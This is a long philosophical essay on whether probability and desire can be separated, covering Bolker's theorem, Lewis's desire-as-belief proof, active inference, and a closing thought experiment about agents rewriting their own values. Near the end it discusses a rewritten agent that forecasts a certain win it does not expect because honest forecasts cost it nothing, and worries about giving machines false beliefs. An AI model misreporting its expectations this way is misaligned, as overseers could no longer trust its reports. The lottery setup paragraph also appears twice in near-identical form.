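Bolker (1966) supplied the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*. The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. One is averaging, which requires that if A ranks above B and they can't both be true, "A or B" ranks between them.

The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better, and no two of them can be true together. If A is less likely than B, "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because it gives a higher chance of C. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good news, A and B are equally likely. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever C we use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* records, Jeffrey admitted that impartiality has little appeal of its own, saying that "the axiom is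 there because we need it".

The test works only when A and B are equally good, and this is why the ranking leaves some probabilities open. Suppose P and V fit an agent's ranking. Bolker's uniqueness theorem says that another pair, P′ and V′, fits it too if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A,

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

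where ad − bc is positive, cV(A) + d is positive for every A, and cV + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. It takes three lines to see why every such pair fits:

1. Let Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). P and Q both add up over propositions that exclude each other, so P′ = cQ + dP and P′V′ = aQ + bP do too, and V′ is therefore an average weighted by P′, as Jeffrey's formula requires.
2. V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d) × (cV(B) + d)].
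3. Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) must be positive, so V′ ranks A above B exactly when V does.

Changing a or b alone only stretches or shifts the scale of value, which most theories of utility allow. The number c makes Jeffrey's theory different. A positive c raises the probability of propositions the agent would like to be true, and a negative c lowers it.

Suppose Nora is waiting to hear whether she has got a job. She gives an offer and a refusal a probability of 0.5 each, and values them at 1 and −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. For an offer, cV + d is 1.5, so the new probability is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the new value is 1/1.5 = 2/3. For a refusal, cV + d is 0.5, so the new probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the new value is −1/0.5 = −2. Suppose another applicant, Olga, has these new probabilities and values. She expects to get the job, would be only mildly pleased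 by an offer and would take a refusal very badly, but she and Nora rank everything in the same order.

This is easy to arrange when there are only two possible results. Adding a third, a place on the waiting list, shows how the change in Olga's values makes up for the change in her beliefs.

| News | Nora's probability | Nora's value | Olga's probability | Olga's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
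| Waiting list | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Offer or refusal | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Each is indifferent between hearing that she is on the waiting list and hearing that she isn't. If Olga had Nora's values but kept her own probabilities, "offer or refusal" would be worth (1/2 − 1/6)/(2/3) = 1/2 to her, so she would prefer it to the waiting list and her ranking would no longer match Nora's.

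### When the freedom disappears

If we give the certain proposition a value of 0, d must be 1, and only c can affect the probabilities. In the example with two results, c can take any value between −1 and 1, so Nora's ranking fits any probability of an offer between 0 and 1. When c is −0.5, the ranking fits a pessimist who assigns an offer a probability of 0.25 and would be overjoyed to get one. Descriptions that fit the same ranking can therefore disagree about whether an offer is more likely than a refusal.

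But the ranking does fix some probabilities. If a proposition is worth 0, like the news that a stranger's coin has landed heads, its probability is the same in every description that fits the ranking. The ranking also fixes the relative probabilities of equally good propositions. It leaves open the probabilities of things the agent hopes for or fears, which are often the ones we most want to know.

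How much Nora's ranking leaves open about her probabilities depends on what else she cares about, because 1 + cV has to be positive for every proposition in the ranking. If she has a sick child, and values a cure at 1,000 and the child's death at −1,000, then c must be between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of a job offer must be between 0.4995 and 0.5005. For someone with such large hopes and fears, the ranking nearly settles the probability of everyday events. But it barely constrains the probability of the cure, which could be anything from almost zero to almost double the original figure.

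If an agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 works and her probabilities are unique. Both limits must be absent, because a desirability scale that is unlimited in only one direction can be transformed into a limited one. Most other theories rule out unlimited utilities because of the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the game's expected value, so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory avoids this because propositions keep the probabilities the agent gives them, so nobody can assign new ones to build such a game.

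It is hard to say what unlimited desirability would look like in a real person. As Broome points out, the person would need to have no best and no worst prospect, but this isn't enough, and Jeffrey's exact condition has no obvious intuitive meaning. I doubt anyone could establish that a particular person meets it.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) defends Jeffrey's framework over Savage's. In the discussion below it, a defender of the framework calls the remaining freedom a built-in form of imprecision. This seems a little misleading, because a person with imprecise beliefs might be unable to say which of two prospects she prefers, or might choose cautiously. Nora's ranking covers every pair of prospects, and each of the probabilities that fit it is precise.

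### Probability and value as directions

Nesov found much the same result in *Bayesian Utility* (2009), where he wrote the desirability of an event as Q divided by P and called Q "shouldness". Q adds up like a probability, and an agent can update it on evidence by the same rule. Nesov concluded that there is nothing inherently "epistemic" about P, since we can mix it with Q without affecting the agent's preferences.

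Abram Demski explains this in *Probability is real and value is complex* with a picture he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow that starts at the origin of a graph and extends right by P and up or down by Q. If A and B exclude each other, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". An arrow's slope is Q/P, which is the proposition's desirability, so better propositions have greater slopes.

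Rotating all the arrows together keeps them in the same order but changes each one's probability and value. The only restriction is that no arrow may reach the vertical, where its probability would be zero. If desirability is unlimited, no rotation is possible in either direction, because some arrows already point almost straight up and others almost straight down.

In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path. She may be in Left World, where the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits, or in Right World, where the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the worlds are equally likely and has no idea yet which path she will take. The table shows her probabilities and values before and after a 30° anticlockwise rotation, with the new probabilities scaled to sum to 1.

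| | Probability | Value | Rotated probability | Rotated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| **Left path overall** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| **Right path overall** | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

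She should take the left path on either description. But on the rotated description, she thinks that if she goes left, she is probably in Right World (0.32 out of 0.43, or 75%), and that if she goes right, she is probably in Left World. One reader asked how her choice could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was weird, but considered it a counterintuitive consequence of Jeffrey's and Bolker's axioms, not a misuse of the picture.

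### How far this supports Dai

Nesov later used the rotation to illustrate Dai's idea that probabilities are part of what an agent cares about. Probability and utility both help determine a ranking, and in his view neither is more objective than the other. He added that someone with a given ranking can't combine it with whatever probabilities she likes.

A variation on Nesov's three-way example shows why. Suppose an applicant values a dream job at 10, an ordinary job at 5 and no job at 0, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. "The dream job or nothing" is worth 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and "the ordinary job or nothing" is worth 2.25/0.9 = 2.5. She therefore prefers to hear "the ordinary job or nothing", although she would rather have the dream job than the ordinary one. No set of values can produce this ranking if the three results are equally likely, because replacing the ordinary job with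 the dream job would always raise the average.

Nesov concluded in 2009 that a prior is "half of preference" and that nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing priors without also working out what we value. His later comments limit this claim to cases where an agent's way of making decisions is already given. If all we have is a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, he thinks probability is much more separate from preference.

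I think the rotation gives Dai less support than Nesov suggests. Dai's weights can favour any worlds the agent cares about, while Bolker's theorem allows only a single number, c, to vary. On Dai's view, an agent may also care a great deal about a terrible world because she wants to improve it, whereas Bolker's formula raises or lowers a proposition's probability strictly according to how good it is, which has more to do with liking than with caring.

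### What would separate Nora from Olga

Suppose the employer offers to toss a fair coin for the job. Nora wouldn't mind, since she already thinks her chances are even. Olga, who puts her chances at 0.75, would seem to have a good reason to refuse.

Savage's theory gets its unique probabilities from people's preferences among acts, and it requires them to rank every possible way of attaching results to events, however absurd. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that would bring nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. Bolker and Jeffrey thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they believe can't happen. In Jeffrey's theory, a person can consider the possibility that a coin lands heads and she gets a job, without having to imagine that the toss determines whether she gets it.

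This objection doesn't rule out Nora's coin, because an employer really could toss one. But if Nora thinks that might happen, her ranking already includes that possibility, and Bolker's formula applies to it as well. To match Nora's ranking completely, Olga must also give herself a 0.75 chance of an offer when it depends on the coin. Olga wouldn't mind the toss either. She believes that the coin lands heads half the time when nothing depends on it, but expects it to land in her favour when a job depends on it.

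An Olga who fully matches Nora is therefore a wishful thinker whose values happen to cancel out her optimism. Even seeing a thousand tosses with nothing at stake, half of them heads, wouldn't change what she expects when a job depends on the coin. We can rule her out if we assume that people judge a coin by its record and not by what they stand to win. This is sensible for most people most of the time, but is an assumption about their beliefs, and we can't tell from the ranking alone whether it is true. The same goes for Demski's traveller. Only the unrotated description fits if she thinks her choice of path is unrelated to which world she is in.

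In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proposed adding the missing information directly, by having the agent rank propositions by how likely she thinks they are as well as by how much she wants them to be true. His axioms govern the likelihood ranking and connect it with the preference ranking, and together the two rankings determine a single set of probabilities.

In the example with two results, suppose Nora says that an offer and a refusal are equally likely. Then 0.5 × (1 + c) must equal 0.5 × (1 − c), so c must be 0. Because c is the only unknown, one judgement that two propositions of different value are equally likely is enough to determine every probability.

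In 1998, Richard Bradley proposed another solution, which uses preferences alone. He added conditionals such as "if the coin lands heads, I will get the job" to the propositions that the agent ranks. Together with axioms about them, these conditionals also make the probabilities unique. But a pair of conditionals like "if heads, I get the job; if tails, I don't" functions much like one of Savage's gambles, so people who object to ranking imaginary gambles may object to ranking some of these too.

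According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave probabilities open, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. Joyce's second ranking won't help economists who accept only what choices can reveal. His method also determines which numbers to use but not what they measure, so it can't refute Dai, who could say that when Nora calls two results equally likely, she is reporting that she cares equally about the worlds where they happen.

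### From "not revealed" to "not real"

Even if a complete ranking can't show whether someone is Nora or Olga, there could still be a difference between them, unless only preferences could make one description true and the other false. *Realism and representations in decision theory* uses the term "constructivists" for people who accept that only preferences could do this, and "realists" for their opponents. This division is close to the one between behaviourists and mentalists.

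Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out an awkward consequence of the constructivist position. Suppose a person maximises expected utility, and we replace each of her probabilities, p, with 9p + 1. Impossible events now get 1, certain events get 10, and each side of a fair coin gets 5.5, so the numbers no longer obey the laws of probability. But they give the same preferences if we also change the formula for evaluating acts, subtracting 1 from each number before multiplying it by a utility. Her preferences can therefore be described with or without probabilities, so the availability of either description doesn't show whether she has probabilities.

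*Realism and representations in decision theory* treats Zynda's numbers as a different notation for the same beliefs, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius express the same temperature. But Nora and Olga disagree about whether an offer is more likely than a refusal, so by the paper's standard their beliefs really differ, as do the beliefs in the two accounts of Mr Smith.

Some of Demski's readers resisted the idea that the rotation makes probability and utility inseparable. One preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probabilities from conditions that any consistent set of beliefs should meet, and brought in utilities only afterwards. Another asked why we should call P a probability at all if we start with only a ranking and split it into a ratio. I think this question is a problem for Nesov's argument. If P is only half of a way to describe preferences, then from mixing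 it with Q we learn about that description. To learn something about belief, we would first need a reason to think that P measures belief.

Financial traders use numbers that mix probability with value. Suppose everyone thinks a market crash has a 20% chance, but a contract that pays $1 in a crash sells for 30 cents because people will need the money more then. Traders can price other contracts by treating 0.3 as the probability of a crash, called the "risk-neutral" probability, and assuming a dollar is worth the same whether or not the market crashes. But someone who wanted to know how likely a crash is would still use 0.2.

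As with the two walkers, realists still need to say what makes one description of Nora correct, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises. Besides asking her about the job, we could watch her toss coins with and without a prize at stake, and check whether she predicts heads more often when she wants heads. Her predictions might be insincere and might not give an exact figure, but they are evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from her ranking.

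## The view that a desire is a kind of belief

Nora and Olga each hope for an offer and have some idea of their chances, whether or not we can tell them apart. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that hoping and expecting are distinct states of mind. On his view, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, even a perfectly rational person's beliefs don't require her to have any particular desire. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". The philosopher David Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996), took this phrase to mean that our actions serve our values according to our credences, which is also how decision theory describes them.

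The rival view is that to desire something is to believe it would be good. Lewis illustrated it in *Desire as belief* (1988) with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane would not, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis, who sided with Hume, replied that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people just as warm ones can. An opponent can accept that you had this cold desire but say that it just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good.

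### Lewis's proof

Lewis stated this position as an equation. Let A be any proposition and let V(A) be its desirability in Jeffrey's sense, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å, which Lewis read as "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. Then for every rational agent,

V(A) = P(Å)

Someone who is 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good therefore wants it to degree 0.7. Lewis also assumed a principle that later writers call Invariance, which says that learning A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. The two assumptions have a surprising consequence:

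1. Before the agent learns anything, V(A) = P(Å).
2. If she learns A, the equation must still hold, so the new desirability of A is P(Å | A).
3. By Invariance, the old and new desirabilities are equal, so P(Å | A) = P(Å).

A and Å must therefore be independent. Because the equation applies to every rational agent, the two must also stay independent whatever an agent learns, which is impossible.

Suppose you missed the department meeting. You give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Meane got the job and 0.5 to the claim that Meane getting it would be good, and you treat the two claims as independent. A colleague then tells you, truthfully, that at least one of the claims is true.

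| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane got the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability that it would be good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same, given that Meane got the job** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The news rules out a case in which hiring Meane would not be good, so the probability that it would be good rises to 2/3. Meane did not get the job in that case, so the probability that hiring Meane would be good, given that Meane got the job, is still 1/2. By the equation, the degree to which you want Meane to have the job should now be 2/3. But if you then learned that Meane had got it, that degree should fall to 1/2, which would violate Invariance.

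If the colleague had instead told you that the two propositions were not both true, the last two rows would have fallen to 1/3 and 0. Because the gap can be wide, it doesn't help to say that desire only roughly matches belief or is proportional to it, as Hájek and Pettit point out. Only agents who were already certain about one of the propositions avoid the problem. Lewis's original 1988 proof reached the same conclusion with a longer argument, using evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. In both articles Lewis kept conditionalisation and rejected the equation.

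### Keeping facts and values apart

The colleague's news is peculiar because it mixes a fact about the vote with a claim about what is good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that keeping the two separate removes the problem. They describe each possible world as a pair: all the ordinary facts, and all the truths about what is good. If the agent's probability for every pair is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its values, learning an ordinary fact never changes her opinion about values. She can then satisfy both the equation and Invariance, provided she applies the equation only to factual propositions whose goodness is purely a question of value.

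The drawback is that this agent can't learn what is good from anything she observes. Most of us would take the department's vote as some evidence that Meane deserved the job, but she can't. Bradley and List allow that facts and values may depend on each other, but argue that Invariance is implausible when they do. In their example, a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump would prefer the scoring to favour jumpers. If he learned that he was going to run an excellent 100 metres, he might prefer it to favour sprinters.

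They argue that three claims can't all be true: desires always match beliefs about what is good, learning that something is true never changes the desire for it, and facts sometimes correlate with values. A follower of Hume rejects the first claim, while an opponent can keep it by rejecting either of the others.

### Whether we can desire what we already have

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject Invariance. Jeffrey's desirability is news value, so a proposition that is certain to be true has a fixed desirability, usually 0. Suppose surviving the day is 1,000 units better than dying, and you are 99.9% sure of surviving. The news that you will survive is then worth 1 and the news that you won't is worth −999, because their probability-weighted average must be 0: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0. Once you are certain of surviving, the news that you will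 is worth 0. Learning a proposition can therefore change its desirability, so Invariance is false on this scale.

Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that the desirability of any proposition is an average over completely specific cases, each of which includes a hypothesis about what is good. We value each case by applying its hypothesis, whatever we believe ourselves. If pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer terribly for ever, Lewis said, that would be good, regardless of his own opinion of pain. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this requires propositions that describe their own goodness, of the form "all this is so, and it would be good if all this were so". They see no reason why someone who believes that rain tomorrow would be good must also accept such propositions.

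Their case against Invariance still depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we hold the value of every complete world fixed, as we did with the walker's 10, 5 and 0, learning A leaves its desirability unchanged and Lewis's proof works. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the numbers merely represent the order of worlds from better to worse, and that this order, which learning doesn't change, is what matters. But that makes the equation less interesting because, as Hájek and Pettit acknowledge, it can hold on one scale for an agent's desires and fail on another that represents them equally well.

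Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the equation on grounds that don't involve Invariance. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the equation your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but no probability can be close to 2. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the equation implies that you should want to save both only about 5% more than you want to save Ann. If six friends were in the water and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, your probability that saving any particular one would be good could be at most one in six.

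The equation fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person instead desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. If the world scores 0 when both friends drown, 1 when one survives and 2 when both survive, saving both is worth twice as much as saving only Ann. Broome thought that Hume's followers and opponents could both accept this, and would disagree only about whether people's desires are what make a world good.

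Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's, but only if the meaning of "good to degree i" changes as the agent learns. The worlds in which you survive the day are good to degree 1 while you are 99.9% sure of surviving, and good to degree 0 once you are certain. This makes sense for the value of news but is strange for goodness, because surviving doesn't become less good when you start to count on it. Broome's milder thesis also faces an impossibility result. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis can hold alongside three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

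### Goodness that depends on the judge

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that the proof assumes that the content of "A is good" stays fixed while the agent's probabilities change. On some theories of ethics, "it is good that Meane got the job" means something like "I approve of Meane getting the job". Its content then depends on the speaker's state of mind, much as the content of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. When the colleague's news changes your probabilities, it may also change which worlds make "A is good" true, so the two sides of the equation can stay equal.

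Lewis foresaw this move and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". If we can pick a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory, and that respectable theories give a principled way to choose the proposition. For example, the right act might be the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences.

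The main problem is explaining disagreement. If you say that hiring Meane was good and I say it wasn't, we are each reporting our own attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike will take such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to argue about. Another problem arises for anyone who hoped to reduce desires to beliefs. If believing that something is good means believing that I approve of it, the belief describes an attitude I already have, so it can hardly be what that attitude consists of.

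### What the proof leaves standing

Lewis did not try to refute every link between desire and belief. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, discusses one that Lewis considered unproblematic:

V(A) = P(G | A)

Here G is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. Learning A doesn't change any probability conditional on A, so this version satisfies Invariance automatically. Lewis objected that it makes all rational agents with the same beliefs want the same things. Campbell's own version avoids this by letting G differ between agents, but then which G an agent has looks very much like a fact about her values.

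We can also easily describe any agent in this way if their utilities have an upper and a lower limit. If we divide the walker's utilities by 10, we get 1 for a dry walk with free hands, 0.5 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for getting wet. We can call these the probabilities that "the walk goes well" given each outcome. The probability that it goes well is then 0.5 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 if she leaves it, so she still takes it. But we made up this proposition to fit her utilities, so the fit doesn't show that she has any belief about it.

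Lewis's result shows that, if Invariance holds and agents conditionalise, no fixed claim about the goodness of A can have a probability that always equals the desirability of A. It doesn't show that beliefs and desires are separate states, since desires could depend on beliefs in some other way. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a follower of Hume could even accept the equation as a rule for rational people without thinking that desires are beliefs. The proof also doesn't help to work out beliefs from choices, because it takes P and V as given.

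### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, treats preferences as probabilities. According to the theory, the brain contains a model that predicts sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, an animal can revise the model, which is perception, or change the world to match the prediction, which is action. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) gives the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and therefore expects to press. The paper quotes a claim by Friston and two colleagues that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

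To choose between plans, the agent works out a quantity called expected free energy, G, and favours plans for which it is low. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

G(u) = D[q(y | u) ‖ p\*(y)] + E[H(y | x)]

- q(y | u) is the probability of observing y if the agent follows plan u.
- p\*(y) is the goal prior, a probability distribution that is high for observations the agent wants.
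- D, the risk, measures how far the predicted observations differ from the goal prior, and is zero when they match.
- E[H(y | x)], the ambiguity, is how unpredictable the observation would be, on average, even to someone who knew the hidden state of the world, x.

Rearranging the terms gives

−G(u) = Σ q(y | u) × ln p\*(y) + information gain

where the information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to tell it about the hidden state. The first part has the form of an expected utility, with ln p\*(y) as the utility of observing y.

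*On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) links this to rewards by making the goal prior proportional to e to the power of the reward. Suppose food has a reward of 2 for the rat and no food has a reward of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the goal prior is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for food and 0.12 for no food. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, as the rewards do. Suppose also that the rat knows its cage so well that neither plan would teach it anything.

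| Plan | Predicted chance of food | Expected reward | −G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.53 |
| Ignore the lever | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.93 |

Pressing scores 1.4 higher on either measure, so the rat acts just like one that maximises expected reward. The match is less exact in longer tasks. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows that the standard method can find the actions that maximise reward when an agent plans one step ahead, but not further. A newer, recursive method can find them over any finite number of steps.

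Information gain also makes the formula differ from ordinary decision theory, in which doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices. Doubling the rat's rewards would double the gap between food and no food in the formula but leave the value of information unchanged, so a rat with something to learn might explore less.

### One distribution or two

The rat's table contains two probabilities of food for each plan. The goal prior assigns food a probability of 0.88 whatever the rat does, while the predicted probability is 0.8 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that writers on active inference often use the same symbol, P(o), for preferred and predicted observations, although the two distributions usually differ. The preferences also tend to stay constant while an agent is running, whereas its beliefs about the hidden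 state change with new evidence.

Kouw's experiments show how independent preferences and beliefs can be. A simulated agent had to navigate a grid to one of two goals. Only one goal held a reward, and a cue at the end of a side corridor showed which. The goal prior gave the reward a probability of 0.998, although without the cue the agent had only an even chance of choosing correctly. The standard agent never looked at the cue and reached the right goal in 45% of 200 trials. When Kouw rewrote the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the agent looked at the cue every time and missed the reward only once. Its knowledge of the grid was the same in both cases. In Kouw's view, desired outcomes "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge".

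*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the theory differently: active inference gives the agent a biased model that blends accurate perception with reward. A related method, control as inference, keeps the model accurate and adds a separate variable for whether things go well, rather like the proposition we made up for the walker. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two methods as different ways of implementing the same symmetry between beliefs and preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) reports that researchers who test active inference on standard learning tasks often use the task's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers, even though the theory is meant to do without reward.

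In planning, then, the theory seems to write beliefs and desires in the same notation without merging them. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities for hidden states and its desires as a prior over observations. It attributes unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model, and these explanations would not be distinct if beliefs and preferences were the same.

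### The dark room

A well-known objection to the theory is that an animal trying to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that minimising expected free energy does favour plans with predictable observations. If the rat cared only about predictability, it would prefer a dark corner where it was certain to get no food, because the entropy of its observations would be 0 there, compared with 0.50 at the lever.

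The usual reply is that animals expect to be fed, so a room without food would surprise them. The formula supports this reply. With a goal prior of 0.88 for food, G is 2.13 for the dark corner and 0.53 for the lever, so the rat presses the lever.

This works only if hunger doesn't change the goal prior. Suppose the rat had spent weeks in the dark without food and, as a good forecaster would, had lowered its probability of food to 0.01. If it used that figure as its goal prior, G would be 0.01 for the dark corner and 3.69 for the lever, so the rat would stay in the corner even though the lever still worked. The reply therefore depends on an expectation of food that doesn't fall after weeks without any. We would expect this of a desire, but it would be a serious fault in a belief.

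In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) build on the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call "first priors", and that these can motivate action. This may well explain how a prediction could function as a desire. But if first priors stay fixed when evidence changes other predictions, belief and desire are still different, as two kinds of prediction.

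### Reaching for a mug

Predictions about the body raise a harder problem for the theory, because here it does use a single state as both belief and desire. On this theory, a person picks up a mug when the brain predicts that the hand is already holding it and reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true. But sensory input indicates that the hand is still on the table. To keep this input from correcting the prediction, the brain must give more weight, or "precision", to the prediction and less to the input.

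Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't represent both the hand's present position and the position the person wants it to reach. Giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence, so a person would have to stop perceiving her movement to make it. Yet experiments show that people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speakers, who need to know where the tongue is as well as where it should go.

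Yon and colleagues also cite conditions in which people's desires don't match their expectations. People with drug addictions can feel a strong compulsion to take a substance they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel an urge to do things they believe will have no effect. The first example is not decisive, since a defender of the theory could say that the person predicts taking the drug without predicting pleasure. But that reply again uses two predictions, while the simplest version of the theory used one.

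They allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and suggest that newer versions of the theory could restore the distinction. These versions have separate predictions about the state of the world and about the agent's own actions, which might serve as beliefs and desires respectively. Yon and colleagues would welcome this change, but think it would mean partly giving up the hope of explaining minds and simpler living things by the same principle.

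## Whether an agent that changes its values should change what it expects

If one state of mind served as both belief and desire, nobody could change what an agent wants without also changing what it expects. In July 2010, a LessWrong commenter posed a thought experiment to Nesov that tests this claim. A superintelligence slowly alters a woman's brain until she cares far more about the versions of herself that win each day's lottery. If probability is a kind of caring, she should now expect to win. The commenter thought that every draw would unpleasantly surprise her.

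The earlier question about a wishful prior concerned the weights an agent starts with. Here the agent starts with ordinary weights, and then someone, perhaps the agent itself, changes them.

### The lottery rewrite

Suppose a £1 ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying £500,000, and the agent values every pound equally. The expected value of buying is 0.000001 × £500,000 − £1 = −£0.50, so the agent doesn't buy. It then considers rewriting itself to care only about the worlds where the ticket wins.

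Suppose an agent is changed to care only about the worlds where it wins a lottery. A ticket costs £1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning £500,000. Whether the change affects what the agent expects depends on how it stores its beliefs and values. If it keeps probabilities and utilities in separate tables, the change sets every utility in the losing worlds to zero and leaves the probabilities alone. The agent still expects to lose, but it now values a ticket at 0.000001 × £499,999, or about £0.50, because the £1 it loses in the losing worlds no longer counts. If the agent uses a single weight for each world both to choose and to predict, the change moves all the weight onto the winning worlds. The agent then expects to win and values a ticket at £499,999.

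| | Value of a ticket | Does it buy? | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either design, before the rewrite** | −0.5 | No | One in a million |
| **Separate tables, after the rewrite** | 0.5 | Yes | One in a million |
| **Single weights, after the rewrite** | 499,999 | Yes | Certain |

Both rewritten agents buy, and either would pay any price below £500,000. Multiplying every total by a million doesn't change which action an agent chooses, so the two differ only in their predictions. If a million agents of either design each entered a separate draw, about 999,999 would lose, but only the agents with separate tables would have predicted that they would lose.

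Paying for accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal the difference. The agent with separate tables cares only about penalties in worlds where it wins, and it can avoid those by forecasting a certain win. Mr Smith overstated his wife's chances for much the same reason. To learn what this agent expects, we would have to read its table of probabilities, or trust it to answer honestly when nothing depends on the answer.

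The two agents would also respond differently to losing. The agent with separate tables expected the world it is now in, but nothing there matters to it, so it has no reason to step out of the way of a bus. The agent with single weights gave zero weight to every world that matches what it now sees. Conditionalising would mean dividing zero by zero, so it can't predict anything.

A milder rewrite would leave the agent able to learn. Suppose it puts one millionth of its weight on worlds where the lottery is ordinary, and the rest on worlds where it wins each draw with probability 0.9. Each loss cuts the total weight of the lucky worlds that still match its record to a tenth of what it was, and barely changes the weight of the ordinary ones. After six losses, the two groups weigh about the same. After twelve, the agent puts its chance of winning at just under two in a million, and a £1 ticket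 is no longer worth buying. On the caring view, the agent still cares about the lucky worlds as much as before, but what it does after twelve losses doesn't affect most of them.

A lasting change would therefore have to remove nearly every trace of the ordinary lottery. Contributors to another LessWrong discussion similarly worried that false beliefs given to machines might not be stable. One noted that doubling the probability of every world where a claim is true is equivalent both to observing evidence for the claim and to changing the machine's utilities.

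### Reasons to refuse

Nesov had argued earlier in the exchange that a changed preference is no longer yours. If so, the woman gains nothing by agreeing to the alteration. The commenter offered the lottery case in reply, objecting that people's preferences change a good deal over a lifetime without turning them into someone else. The alteration need not be more sudden than changes people have already been through.

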